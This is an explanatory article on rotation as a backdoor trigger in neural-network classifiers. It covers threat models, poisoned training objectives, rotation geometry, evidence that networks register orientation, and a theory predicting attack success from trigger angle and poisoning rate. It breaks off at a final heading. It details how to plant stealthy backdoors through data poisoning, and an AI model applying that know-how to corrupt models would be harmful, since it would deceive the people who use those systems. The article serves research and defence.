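# Rotation as a Backdoor Trigger in Neural Networks

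## What a backdoor is and what a rotation does to the data

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a certain feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. Most research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, and most triggers are things an attacker adds to the picture, such as a sticker or a pattern of pixels. A smaller line of work, dating from about 2019, uses the orientation of the input instead. For example, a backdoored model may label a stop sign correctly when it is upright but label it as a speed limit sign when it is tilted. Researchers have tried the same with 3D scans turned by a few degrees and with radio signals whose phase has shifted.

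### Training and poisoning

A classifier gets its ordinary behaviour from examples. In supervised learning a developer collects inputs $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$ and fixes the structure of a network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the label: it is small when the network puts a high probability on the correct label and large when it does not. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the goal of training as finding the weights with the smallest total loss over all $S$ examples:

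$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Real training algorithms only approximate this minimum. The sum weights every example equally, regardless of who supplied it or whether its label is correct, and this is the property that matters for backdoors.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and later to inputs to the finished model. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

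What else the attacker can do varies from paper to paper. In BadNets, the user hands the training to an outside firm or downloads a ready-made network, and the attacker can change the settings of the training algorithm or even write the weights by hand. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, someone inside a data-collection team who slips in a few examples and knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training set.

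The usual threat model for rotation triggers is close to this weaker one. *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who can alter a small share of the training data but does not control the training or know the network's structure or weights. Once the model is in use, the attacker either uploads a rotated image or places a rotated object where the victim's camera will capture it.

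*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes an attacker who can change only the data, but its method changes every image. It rotates a few images by a chosen angle and relabels them. It also rotates each of the others by a small random angle and keeps its label, so that only the chosen angle works as a trigger. This requires someone who publishes or curates the whole dataset; an insider who adds a handful of files could not do it.

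All of these attackers can also change labels. NIST treats "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker cannot change labels, as a separate category. The attacker may face this limit because the user checks the labels before training, for example. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a study of 3D shapes, tested both kinds of attack. It used rotation as the trigger in the attack with changed labels. For the clean-label attack, it instead used a small extra object, such as a ball, placed near the shape.

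### Patches and rotations

The most familiar trigger is a patch. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits, and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of stop signs. Later papers tend to describe the BadNets trigger as a small white square. A patch has its own location and content, separate from the content of the original image, so the patched image differs from the clean one only in one small region.

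A rotation adds no foreign object to the image, so an inspector looking at a rotated sign would find only a tilted sign. The difference between an image and its rotated copy spreads over most of the picture and varies from image to image, because it depends on what the image shows. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly puts "transformation-based" triggers in their own category, separate from patches, faint blended patterns and natural attributes such as glasses.

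A rotation trigger gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for their trigger was dark in every clean digit, so the trigger could never appear by accident. A rotation can, because real signs sometimes lean. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), the paper behind the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, lists rotation among the variations that a sign classifier has to handle. The trigger angle therefore has to be rare as well as recognisable. Wu and colleagues give the example of a stop sign at 45°, which hardly ever occurs because most stop signs stand upright.

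In digital experiments, rotation can also add artifacts to the image. When software rotates a square image inside a square frame, the corners of the frame are left empty, and standard programs fill them with black. Wu and colleagues point out that these black triangles could themselves serve as a trigger, in which case the experiment would be measuring something like a patch attack. They avoided this by rotating a wider view of each scene and then cropping it to size. To fill the crop completely after a rotation of angle $\theta$ (up to 90°), the wider view must be $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ times as wide as the crop, which is 1.24 times at 16° and 1.41 times at 45°. Rotation still blurs the image slightly, because most rotated pixels land between grid positions and the software has to blend neighbouring values.

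### The poisoned objective

Suppose the training set holds $n$ clean examples and $m$ poisoned ones. To make a poisoned example the attacker takes an input $x_j$, turns it by the trigger angle $\beta$ (written $R_\beta$) and gives it the target label $y_t$. Whoever trains the network on this set is then minimising, without knowing it, the objective that Wu and colleagues write as two sums:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(R_\beta x_j),\, y_t\big)$$

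The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second is small only if the network gives rotated inputs the target label. A large network can usually make both sums small, provided that it responds differently to rotated and upright inputs. At $\beta = 0$, the two sums would require different labels for the same picture. The same conflict would arise at every angle if the network ignored orientation, so the attack depends on ordinary networks being sensitive to it.

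The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate, $\rho = m/(n+m)$. GTSRB contains 51,840 images of road signs in 43 classes, and Wu and colleagues count 39,211 of them in their training set (the copy on Hugging Face has 39,209). At their lowest rate, 0.01%, the attacker alters about four images, so the second sum has four terms while the first has more than 39,000. Wu and colleagues also used a face-recognition set with 10,000 training photographs, where the same rate amounts to one photograph.

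### Measuring success

An attacker wants two numbers to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that get their correct label, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the target label. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, adapted to a rotation, they are

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(R_\beta x) = y_t\big]$$

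with $x$ drawn from test data that played no part in the training. Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because a user will normally test a model before relying on it, and will reject one that performs badly. For this reason papers compare it with the accuracy of a network trained on clean data, and treat a small drop as a sign of stealth.

Papers differ on which inputs to count when calculating attack success rate. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, leave out inputs whose true label is already the target. The formula above includes them, and they can count as successes even when the network has no backdoor. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten equally large classes, so about a tenth of its test images belong to the target class. This is probably why Xu and colleagues report an attack success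 rate of 9.98% for an unpoisoned network on that dataset.

The success rate also depends on which images are tested. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, the attacker poisons images from a single class, such as stop signs, and the rate covers only rotated stop signs. In another, the attacker can poison images from any class, and the rate covers rotated images from all classes. The second task is harder, so a success rate in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in the other.

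### The geometry of a turn

A rotation acts on positions. Put the origin at the centre of an image, and a turn by $\theta$ moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses this matrix, plus a term for sideways shifts, to study how small movements of the image affect classifiers.

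To see how far a pixel travels, join its old position, its new position and the centre. The result is a triangle with two sides of length $r$, the pixel's distance from the centre, and an angle $\theta$ between them. The third side is the displacement:

$$d = 2r \sin(\theta/2)$$

Xu and colleagues rotated 32-pixel-wide images by 16°. A pixel at the middle of an edge, $r = 16$ pixels from the centre, moves by $32 \sin 8°$, or about 4.5 pixels. A corner pixel moves 6.3 pixels, the centre does not move, and the average is about 3.4. A 90° turn would move the same edge pixel 22.6 pixels. A human viewer still recognises the sign at once after a shift of four or five pixels, but the shift is large by the measure used in much research on fooling classifiers, which compares the two images pixel by pixel at fixed positions. Engstrom and colleagues make this point about small rotations in general.

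A 3D shape usually reaches a network as a point cloud, a list of points with three coordinates each. Turning the shape about the vertical axis, here called $z$, changes the two horizontal coordinates exactly as in the image and leaves the height alone:

$$R_z(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* that any other rotation in space is a product of turns about the three axes. Li and colleagues used the vertical axis alone, with angles as small as 5°. To keep the disturbance low, they limited the spectral norm of the rotation matrix minus the identity, which is the largest factor by which this difference can stretch a vector. For a rotation by $\theta$, the norm equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$, the same factor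 as in the image. At 5° it is 0.087, so each point moves by a little under 9% of its distance from the axis. A point cloud has no grid, so rotating it causes no black corners or blending, and turning the shape back restores it apart from rounding.

In a radio signal nothing turns physically. A receiver stores each sample of the signal as two numbers, the in-phase component $I$ and the quadrature component $Q$. Plotted as a point in the plane, the pair gives the amplitude of the wave as the distance from the origin and its phase as the angle. Shifting the phase by $\theta$ therefore rotates the point:

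$$\begin{pmatrix} I' \\ Q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} I \\ Q \end{pmatrix}$$

Each example in Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's data consists of 128 such pairs, and the attacker rotates them all by the same angle. The rotation matrix in their paper has the minus sign in the lower left, so a positive angle there means a rotation in the opposite direction. The rotation changes neither the amplitudes nor the power of the transmitted signal.

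### Rigid transformations and centring

Rotations belong to the rigid transformations, or isometries, the movements that preserve the distance between every two points of an object:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert = \lVert x - y \rVert \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

Besides rotation, the common isometries are translation, which shifts every point by the same vector, and reflection. The isometries that leave the origin in place are exactly those given by matrices $A$ with $A^{T}A = I$. The determinant of $A$ is $+1$ for a rotation and $-1$ for an isometry that turns a left hand into a right one.

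A translation would seem the simplest trigger of all, but for point clouds it rarely survives the preparation of the data. Programs commonly centre a cloud by subtracting the mean $\bar{x}$ of its points. If an attacker has shifted every point by $b$, the mean has shifted by $b$ as well, and the two cancel:

$$(x_i + b) - (\bar{x} + b) = x_i - \bar{x}$$

Centring a rotated point cloud leaves it rotated, since $Rx_i - R\bar{x} = R(x_i - \bar{x})$. Centring does remove translations, so Zhao and colleagues leave them out of their study. Image classifiers often have no comparable step, so Xu and colleagues could use a six-pixel shift to the right as a second trigger alongside the 16° rotation.

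A developer could also try to standardise orientation, for instance by turning every shape so that its longest direction lies along a fixed axis. Zhao and colleagues mention this remedy but say that such methods tend to increase computing time or reduce accuracy. Standardising can seem unnecessary, because the objects in many 3D datasets already share a common pose. Li and colleagues based their trigger on this shared pose. If every chair in the training set faces the same way, a chair turned by even a few degrees is unusual.

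## Experiments showing that networks register rotation

A rotation backdoor depends on the network's sensitivity to orientation, which researchers have tested many times in networks without backdoors. The simplest test is to rotate the test images and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Accuracy on rotated images

Engstrom and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). In the milder version, they rotated each image by a random angle of up to 30° in either direction. In the harsher version, they tried 31 evenly spaced angles within the same range and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. They then trained new networks on randomly rotated and shifted images and repeated the harsher test.

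| Test set | Unrotated | Random angle | Worst of 31 angles | Worst of 31 angles, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 76.33% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% | 47.25% |

When the search also covered shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, the ordinary networks' accuracy fell to 26% on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on ImageNet.

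Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a good deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy at the worst angle by only about two points and lowered accuracy on unrotated images by ten. Engstrom and colleagues got better ImageNet results with a slower method that drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised accuracy at the worst angle to 61% without lowering accuracy on unrotated images.

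Rotating an image pushes some of its content out of the frame, but this loss does not explain the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image, wide enough that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the bordered images. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 74% to 24% at the worst angle. The way the empty corners are filled does affect accuracy. Networks trained with black filling did markedly worse on images whose corners held a mirrored copy of the picture, and vice versa.

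A fall in accuracy is not enough to make rotation a usable trigger. The angles that caused errors differed from image to image, and for a single image they were often scattered across the range, with correct answers in between. A backdoor needs a sign of rotation that is much the same for every image, so that one rule can apply to all of them.

### Newer models

Image networks have since grown much larger and are trained on far more pictures, but their output still depends on orientation. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated written characters and passed them through four widely used image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that other programs can use. The encoders included CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The features of a character and its rotated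 copy stayed very similar up to about 30° and became less similar at larger angles, most of all in DINOv2. This suggests that a small rotation changes the features of a ready-made encoder only slightly. Poisoned training could amplify that change, because training alters the encoder's weights.

The effect also appears without any digital rotation. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) tested CLIP on a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. As the toys turned, CLIP's match scores for ten text descriptions changed by statistically significant amounts. The black corners and blended pixels that digital rotation produces can't explain these changes, but the turntable also brought different sides of the toys into view.

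In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025), a classifier that used the fixed features of ResNet50, a common image network, labelled 48.63% of rotated images correctly. Adding a module trained to make the features approximately invariant raised this to 70.06%. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that even shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed the features of about 40% of test images in DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP.

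The evidence from chatbots that accept images is more mixed. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models 50 photographs in four orientations and asked them to pick the rotation from four options. GPT-5 was right on all the upright photographs and 81% of the upside-down ones, but on only 41% of those turned 90° anticlockwise and 59% of those turned 270°. People scored between 97% and 99% in every orientation. The models mostly confused the two sideways positions with each other. Niu and colleagues could not tell whether the image encoder supplied too little information or the rest of the model failed to use it.

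Qiu and colleagues tested whether models could tell when one image could be a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs when the images were photographs but only 53% when they were printed letters. A model can recognise a dog at any angle and still register the angle, so success on photographs does not mean that GPT-5.2 ignores orientation.

### Networks trained to find the angle

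A more direct test is to train a network to report the rotation. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, did this as a way to learn useful features without human labels. They showed the network each image $x$ in four orientations, 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and trained it to name the orientation. If $F^{k}$ is the probability that the network gives to the $k$-th orientation, the loss for one image is

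$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\log F^{k}\big(R_{90(k-1)}\,x\big)$$

which is small when the network puts a high probability on the correct orientation every time.

The task is possible because people usually photograph things upright. The rotation can be worked out from a picture of a dog, though not from one of a ball. Gidaris and colleagues chose multiples of 90° partly because software can produce them by flipping the image and swapping its rows and columns. This leaves no blur or empty corners, so the network had to rely on what the picture showed. Its activity was strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as in a network trained to name objects.

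The features also helped with recognising objects. Gidaris and colleagues froze the early layers of a network trained only on rotations and trained the later layers to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 91.16%, against 92.80% for the same architecture trained entirely on object labels and 72.50% when the frozen layers held random weights. A network can therefore detect orientation and recognise objects with largely the same early features. It is plausible, then, that an ordinary classifier already computes much of what a rotation backdoor would need, though the experiment did not test whether features learned from object labels can detect rotation.

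Quarter turns are much coarser than the 16° trigger that Xu and colleagues used. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate any angle from 0° to 360°. With about 117,000 training photographs, the best method had a mean error of 3.76°, compared with about 21° for a 2015 system on similar images. On a smaller collection of photographs with clear signs of which way is up, the best mean error was 0.81°. These results also help with the puzzle of the sideways photographs. Confusing 90° with 270° is an error of 180°, so with a mean error of 3.76°, this could happen on at most about 2% of images. The photographs therefore contain enough information for a network trained for the purpose to usually tell the two rotations apart.

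Woehrer also found that several networks had learned to estimate the angle from traces of JPEG compression instead of the photograph's content. JPEG compression stores a photograph in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave a faint grid that turns with the photograph when software rotates it. Woehrer suppressed the effect in the large experiment by saving every rotated image as a new JPEG, and the 3.76° figure comes from these images.

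The same shortcut could affect backdoor experiments. If the original photographs were JPEGs, the cropping that Wu and colleagues used to remove black corners would not remove the tilted grid. A backdoor that relied on the grid would work on digitally rotated files but fail on a real tilted sign.

### One rotation for each class

In all of these experiments, the angle was unrelated to what the picture showed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds*, examined what happens when the two are related. They wanted owners to be able to publish collections of 3D scans without strangers training useful models on them, so they looked for changes that leave each shape recognisable to people but ruin any network trained on the collection.

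The experiments used ModelNet10, a set of 3D shapes in ten classes, and PointNet, an early and widely used network for point clouds. Each network was trained on shapes rotated in one of three ways, then tested on untransformed shapes. In the first, every shape got its own random rotation of up to 20° about each of the three axes. In the second, every shape got the same rotation, 10° about each axis. In the third, each class got its own rotation, so all chairs turned one way and all beds another. The experiments repeated this comparison with scaling, which shrinks a shape.

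| Transformation of the training shapes | Accuracy with rotation | Accuracy with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.32% | 89.32% |
| Random for each shape | 91.52% | 87.78% |
| The same for every shape | 87.89% | 79.41% |
| One for each class | 29.85% | 20.81% |

Random rotation slightly improved accuracy, as augmentation often does, and a single rotation for the whole dataset did little harm. Accuracy collapsed only when the rotation depended on the class. The rotation column is not a perfectly fair comparison, because the class-wise rotations went up to 120° about the vertical axis while the random ones stopped at 20°. The scaling column avoids this problem because both the random and the class-wise versions shrank shapes to between 60% and 80% of their original size. Accuracy still collapsed only when the scaling factor depended on the class.

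Wang and colleagues repeated the class-wise experiment with four more networks. Average accuracy across all five networks was 45.55% with rotation and 19.56% with rotation and scaling together, compared with about 90% for networks trained on untransformed shapes. The figures vary a lot between runs. PointNet scored 46.70% with class-wise rotation here and 29.85% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because each run draws new random angles for the classes.

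### The permutation control

Low accuracy on ordinary shapes could mean that the rotations spoiled the training data, so the network learned nothing useful, or that the network learned to rely on the rotation and failed without it. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by testing the same PointNet on rotated shapes.

Accuracy was 99.67% when each test shape had the rotation assigned to its own class, 29.85% when the shapes were unrotated, and 10.68% when the rotations were swapped between classes, so that a chair might have the rotation assigned to beds. The network had learned to map rotation to label. A wrong rotation reduced accuracy more than no rotation, as one would expect if it led the network to predict another class.

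The shapes remained recognisable after class-wise rotation and scaling. PointNet trained on ordinary data labelled 55.51% of the transformed test shapes correctly, and the average over four networks was 67.73%. The network in the permutation test could have used the same information about shape, but its predictions mostly followed the rotation.

The other transformations showed the same pattern more weakly. With shear, which slants a shape, accuracy was 97.91% when the transformation matched the class and 58.37% after the exchange. With twisting, the figures were 94.05% and 60.68%. Rotation had the widest gap of the six transformations tested, at 89 percentage points.

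Accuracy does not show which wrong labels the network gave. The most informative measure would be the share of exchanged shapes that received the label belonging to their new rotation, which is close to what attack success rate measures for a backdoor. That share could be high given an accuracy of 10.68%, but accuracy alone does not establish it.

### Networks that cannot use the rotation

If networks fail on this data because they rely on the rotation, a network that cannot detect rotation should be safe. *Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2019) presents such a network, RIConv. For each small neighbourhood of points, RIConv picks a reference point and finds the neighbourhood's centre. It then describes every other point by its distances to these two and by two angles, instead of using its coordinates directly. These numbers stay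 the same however the shape is rotated.

Zhang and colleagues compared RIConv with PointNet on ModelNet40, a dataset of shapes in 40 classes. They trained both networks on shapes rotated about the vertical axis and tested them on shapes rotated in any direction. PointNet's accuracy fell from 87.0% on vertical-axis rotations to 12.8% on arbitrary ones, while RIConv's stayed at about 86%.

Wang and colleagues then trained RIConv on ModelNet10 with class-wise rotation. It scored 91.38% on ordinary shapes, while nine networks without built-in rotation invariance scored between 30% and 59%. With class-wise scaling, which changes distances, RIConv scored only 42.24%. 3DGCN, which ignores scale but not rotation, scored 89.40% with class-wise scaling and 36.50% with class-wise rotation. Each network scored well only with the transformation that its design removes. LGR-Net was an exception, scoring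 only 43.72% with class-wise rotation even though Wang and colleagues describe it as rotation-invariant too.

### How far this carries over to backdoors

Wang and colleagues' method assumes that the owner transforms every training example. The rotation then helps to predict the label throughout the training set, so learning anything else does little to reduce the network's loss. In a backdoor attack with a poisoning rate of 1%, 99% of examples keep their usual orientation. The network can reduce its loss on those only by learning the shapes, which the attacker wants because it keeps clean accuracy high.

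In one of their experiments, they gave each of some classes its own fixed rotation and scaling, and applied random ones to the shapes in the remaining classes. Average accuracy over four networks fell steadily as the number of classes with a fixed transformation rose, from 78.42% with none to 59.28% with four and 21.48% with all ten. Every shape in an affected class received the same transformation, whereas a backdoor attacker alters a few shapes and leaves others in the same class unchanged.

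The labels also differ. Wang and colleagues kept every label correct, so a chair's shape and its rotation both predicted the label "chair" during training. A poisoned chair may be labeled "bed". To fit that label, the network has to learn from a handful of examples that one particular rotation overrides the shape, even though shape predicts the label in thousands of others.

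## Theory: how an angle becomes a label

A network trained on poisoned data has to fit two conflicting rules, the ordinary one for upright inputs and the attacker's for tilted ones. Theorists have studied when one model can learn both, how many poisoned examples it needs to learn the attacker's rule, and where the boundary between the two falls. Most of their results concern triggers that add the same pattern to every input. Wu and colleagues analyze angles directly in a short appendix, but the other results apply only partly to rotation.

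### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give the example of a linear classifier, which labels an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of weights. Suppose that inputs have $d$ coordinates but all real inputs lie in a flat subspace of only $s$ dimensions, and let $u$ be a unit vector perpendicular to that subspace. Then $u\cdot x = 0$ for every real input, so adding any multiple of $u$ to the weights changes no prediction on real data:

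$$(w + cu)\cdot x = w\cdot x$$

Now let the attacker add $au$ to an input as the trigger. If $w$ itself lies in the subspace, the score of the triggered input is

$$(w + cu)\cdot(x + au) = w\cdot x + ca$$

and a large enough $ca$ decides the sign whatever $x$ is. Poisoned examples push $c$ to such a value during training. Clean examples do not push back, because they have no component along $u$. Manoj and Blum describe this as learning "two classifiers in one".

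To cover other kinds of model, they define memorization capacity as the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs that the learner can memorise. The learner can memorise the sets if, for every way of giving each set one of two labels, it has a rule available that assigns those labels and still agrees with the true rule on real inputs with probability 1. In the linear example, the capacity is at least $d - s$.

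A backdoor needs capacity for only one set, the inputs that carry the trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if this capacity is at least one, and that no attack can meet their criteria if it is zero. They assume that the learner picks the rule with the fewest training errors and that the trigger leaves an input's true label unchanged. A tilted stop sign meets the second assumption because it is still a stop sign, but an arrow turned by 90° does not, because it points in a different direction.

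The number of poisoned examples their theorem requires depends on the complexity of the available rules and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so a tiny share of a huge dataset can be enough. The theorem gives no useful figure for a modern network, though, because the required number grows with a complexity measure that is enormous for a model with millions of weights.

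In another of their examples, the inputs are points on a line, which resembles an axis of angles. The true rule switches between two labels $s$ times, and the learner can use rules with up to $d$ switches. Each exception requires two switches, one into the attacker's label and one back out, so the capacity is at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down. A network that gives the target label only between 10° and 25° likewise needs two switches that the clean rule does not have.

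For a network whose output does not depend on the input's orientation, the capacity for rotations is zero, because any rule that labels upright inputs correctly also labels rotated ones correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a rotation backdoor in such a network.

The definition fits rotation less well in one respect, because it requires the poisoned rule to agree with the true rule on real inputs with probability 1. Inputs with the trigger must therefore essentially never occur naturally. Stop signs rotated by 45° are rare enough to nearly meet this requirement, but those rotated by 10° are not.

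### How few poisoned examples are enough

A single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in some simple models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves this for linear models and for a basic type of neural network. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. In this proof, the attacker knows only general facts, such as the size of the training set, a limit on the size of the inputs and the training settings.

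The proof relies on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every training example. The poisoned example lies far out along such a direction, where its effect on the weights exceeds the combined effect of the clean data. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to an input.

The clean task suffers little. If the clean data do not vary at all along the chosen direction, the best poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as the best model trained without the poisoned example. The reason is the one in the linear example above: the weights split into two perpendicular parts, and clean inputs interact with only one of them. For other data, Peinemann and colleagues adapt an earlier bound:

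$$r^{\text{clean}} \le \frac{1}{1 - 1/n}\; r^{\text{poisoned}}$$

Here $r$ is the average gap between the trained model and the best possible predictor, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The gap is measured on clean data on the left side of the bound and on the poisoned mixture on the right. With 1,000 examples the factor is 1.001. The bound guarantees good performance on clean data only if the model has learned the poisoned mixture well.

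In experiments on tasks such as detecting spam and classifying handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the models gave every triggered test input the target label, and their accuracy on clean data fell modestly or not at all.

This attack makes up for the lack of examples with a stronger trigger, so it cannot be copied with a rotation. On CIFAR-10, the vector added at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image, with each image treated as a list of pixel values. Rotating an image only moves its pixel values around, so this length stays roughly the same, and no rotation can exceed 180°. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would catch such an unusual example.

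One rotated example can still be enough in an easy case. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained face-recognition networks, and their backdoor had to work for only one person's face. When they poisoned a single photograph of that person, rotated by 45°, the attack succeeded on all the test photographs of that person rotated by the same angle.

### A mixture of angles

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues allow for natural tilt. They assume that the angles of clean images follow a bell curve centred on zero, $N(0,\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the typical tilt. Turning images by the trigger angle $\beta$ moves the whole curve, so the poisoned angles follow $N(\beta,\sigma^2)$. (They cut each curve off at half a turn from its centre, which makes no practical difference when $\sigma$ is a few degrees.) With poisoning rate $\rho$, the angles in the training set follow the mixture

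$$p(x) = (1-\rho)\,N(x;0,\sigma^2) + \rho\,N(x;\beta,\sigma^2)$$

Suppose that a classifier recognises the object perfectly and also knows its angle $x$. It then has to decide only whether the image is clean or poisoned. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is the target $y_t$ is the poisoned share of the density at that angle:

$$P(y_t \mid x) = \frac{\rho\,N(x;\beta,\sigma^2)}{(1-\rho)\,N(x;0,\sigma^2) + \rho\,N(x;\beta,\sigma^2)}$$

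Dividing this by the probability of the clean label gives the odds, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_t\mid x)}{1-P(y_t\mid x)} = \frac{x^2-(x-\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} = \frac{\beta}{\sigma^2}\Big(x-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big) - \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

The $x^2$ terms cancel, so the log-odds rise in a straight line as the angle grows. They cross zero at

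$$x^* = \frac{\beta}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

and above this angle the target label wins. If half the examples were poisoned, the boundary would lie midway between the two curves, at $\beta/2$. The second term moves it towards larger angles because poisoned examples are rare.

A test image that the attacker turns by $\beta$ also has its own natural tilt, so its total angle follows $N(\beta,\sigma^2)$. The predicted attack success rate is the share of these angles above $x^*$:

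$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta-x^*}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The trigger angle matters only in proportion to the natural spread: a 15° trigger with a spread of 5° does as well as a 30° trigger with a spread of 10°.

### A worked example

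Suppose $\sigma = 5°$, a value chosen for illustration, not measured. For a 15° trigger and a poisoning rate of 1%, $\sigma^2/\beta$ is 1.67° and $\ln 99$ is 4.60. Their product is 7.7°, and adding half the trigger angle gives a boundary of 15.2°. Slightly under half of the triggered images fall above this boundary. The table compares such predictions with the success rates that Wu and colleagues measured on GTSRB road signs when they poisoned images from many classes.

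| Trigger angle | Poisoning rate | Boundary $x^*$ | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.3% | 17.2° | 33% | 32% |
| 15° | 1% | 15.2° | 49% | 58% |
| 15° | 3% | 13.3° | 63% | 72% |
| 30° | 1% | 18.8° | 99% | 80% |

The match at 15° depends partly on the choice of $\sigma$. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model would predict a success rate of 74% with $\sigma = 4°$ and 28% with $\sigma = 6°$. A single value of $\sigma$ also roughly reproduces the rise in success over a tenfold range of poisoning rates, which is better evidence for the model.

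The model also predicts a small drop in clean accuracy, because a few clean images are naturally tilted past the boundary. For the 15° trigger, these make up about 0.1% of clean images at a rate of 1% and 0.4% at 3%. The measured drops were larger, at 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points.

The same reasoning helps explain why attacks on a single class need so few images. If the attacker poisons only stop signs, the relevant rate is the poisoned share of stop signs, not of the whole dataset. GTSRB has about 910 training images per class on average, so ten poisoned stop signs are 0.025% of the dataset but roughly 1% of the stop signs. With a 15° trigger, these ten images gave the attack a 57% success rate, almost the same as the 58% from poisoning 1% of images across all classes. But at the lowest rate tested, four poisoned stop signs gave only 15%, well below the formula's prediction.

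The prediction error at 30° is more serious. With a spread of 5°, hardly any clean sign leans far enough to be confused with a poisoned one, so the model predicts success of 98% or more at all three rates. Measured success ranges from 60% at the lowest rate to 88% at the highest. A larger $\sigma$ does not solve the problem. Raising it to about 7.6° would lower the 30° prediction to 80%, but would also lower the 15° prediction to 9%.

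The likely reason is that the theoretical model describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data, which measures the angle exactly and uses the true shape of both curves. The real network had to learn from pixels, with only about 400 poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate. It had to detect the tilt on many kinds of sign and let it override everything else in the image. The theoretical model's predictions are therefore most useful at small angles, where natural tilt is the main obstacle. At large angles, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more.

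### Why the peak is not at 180°

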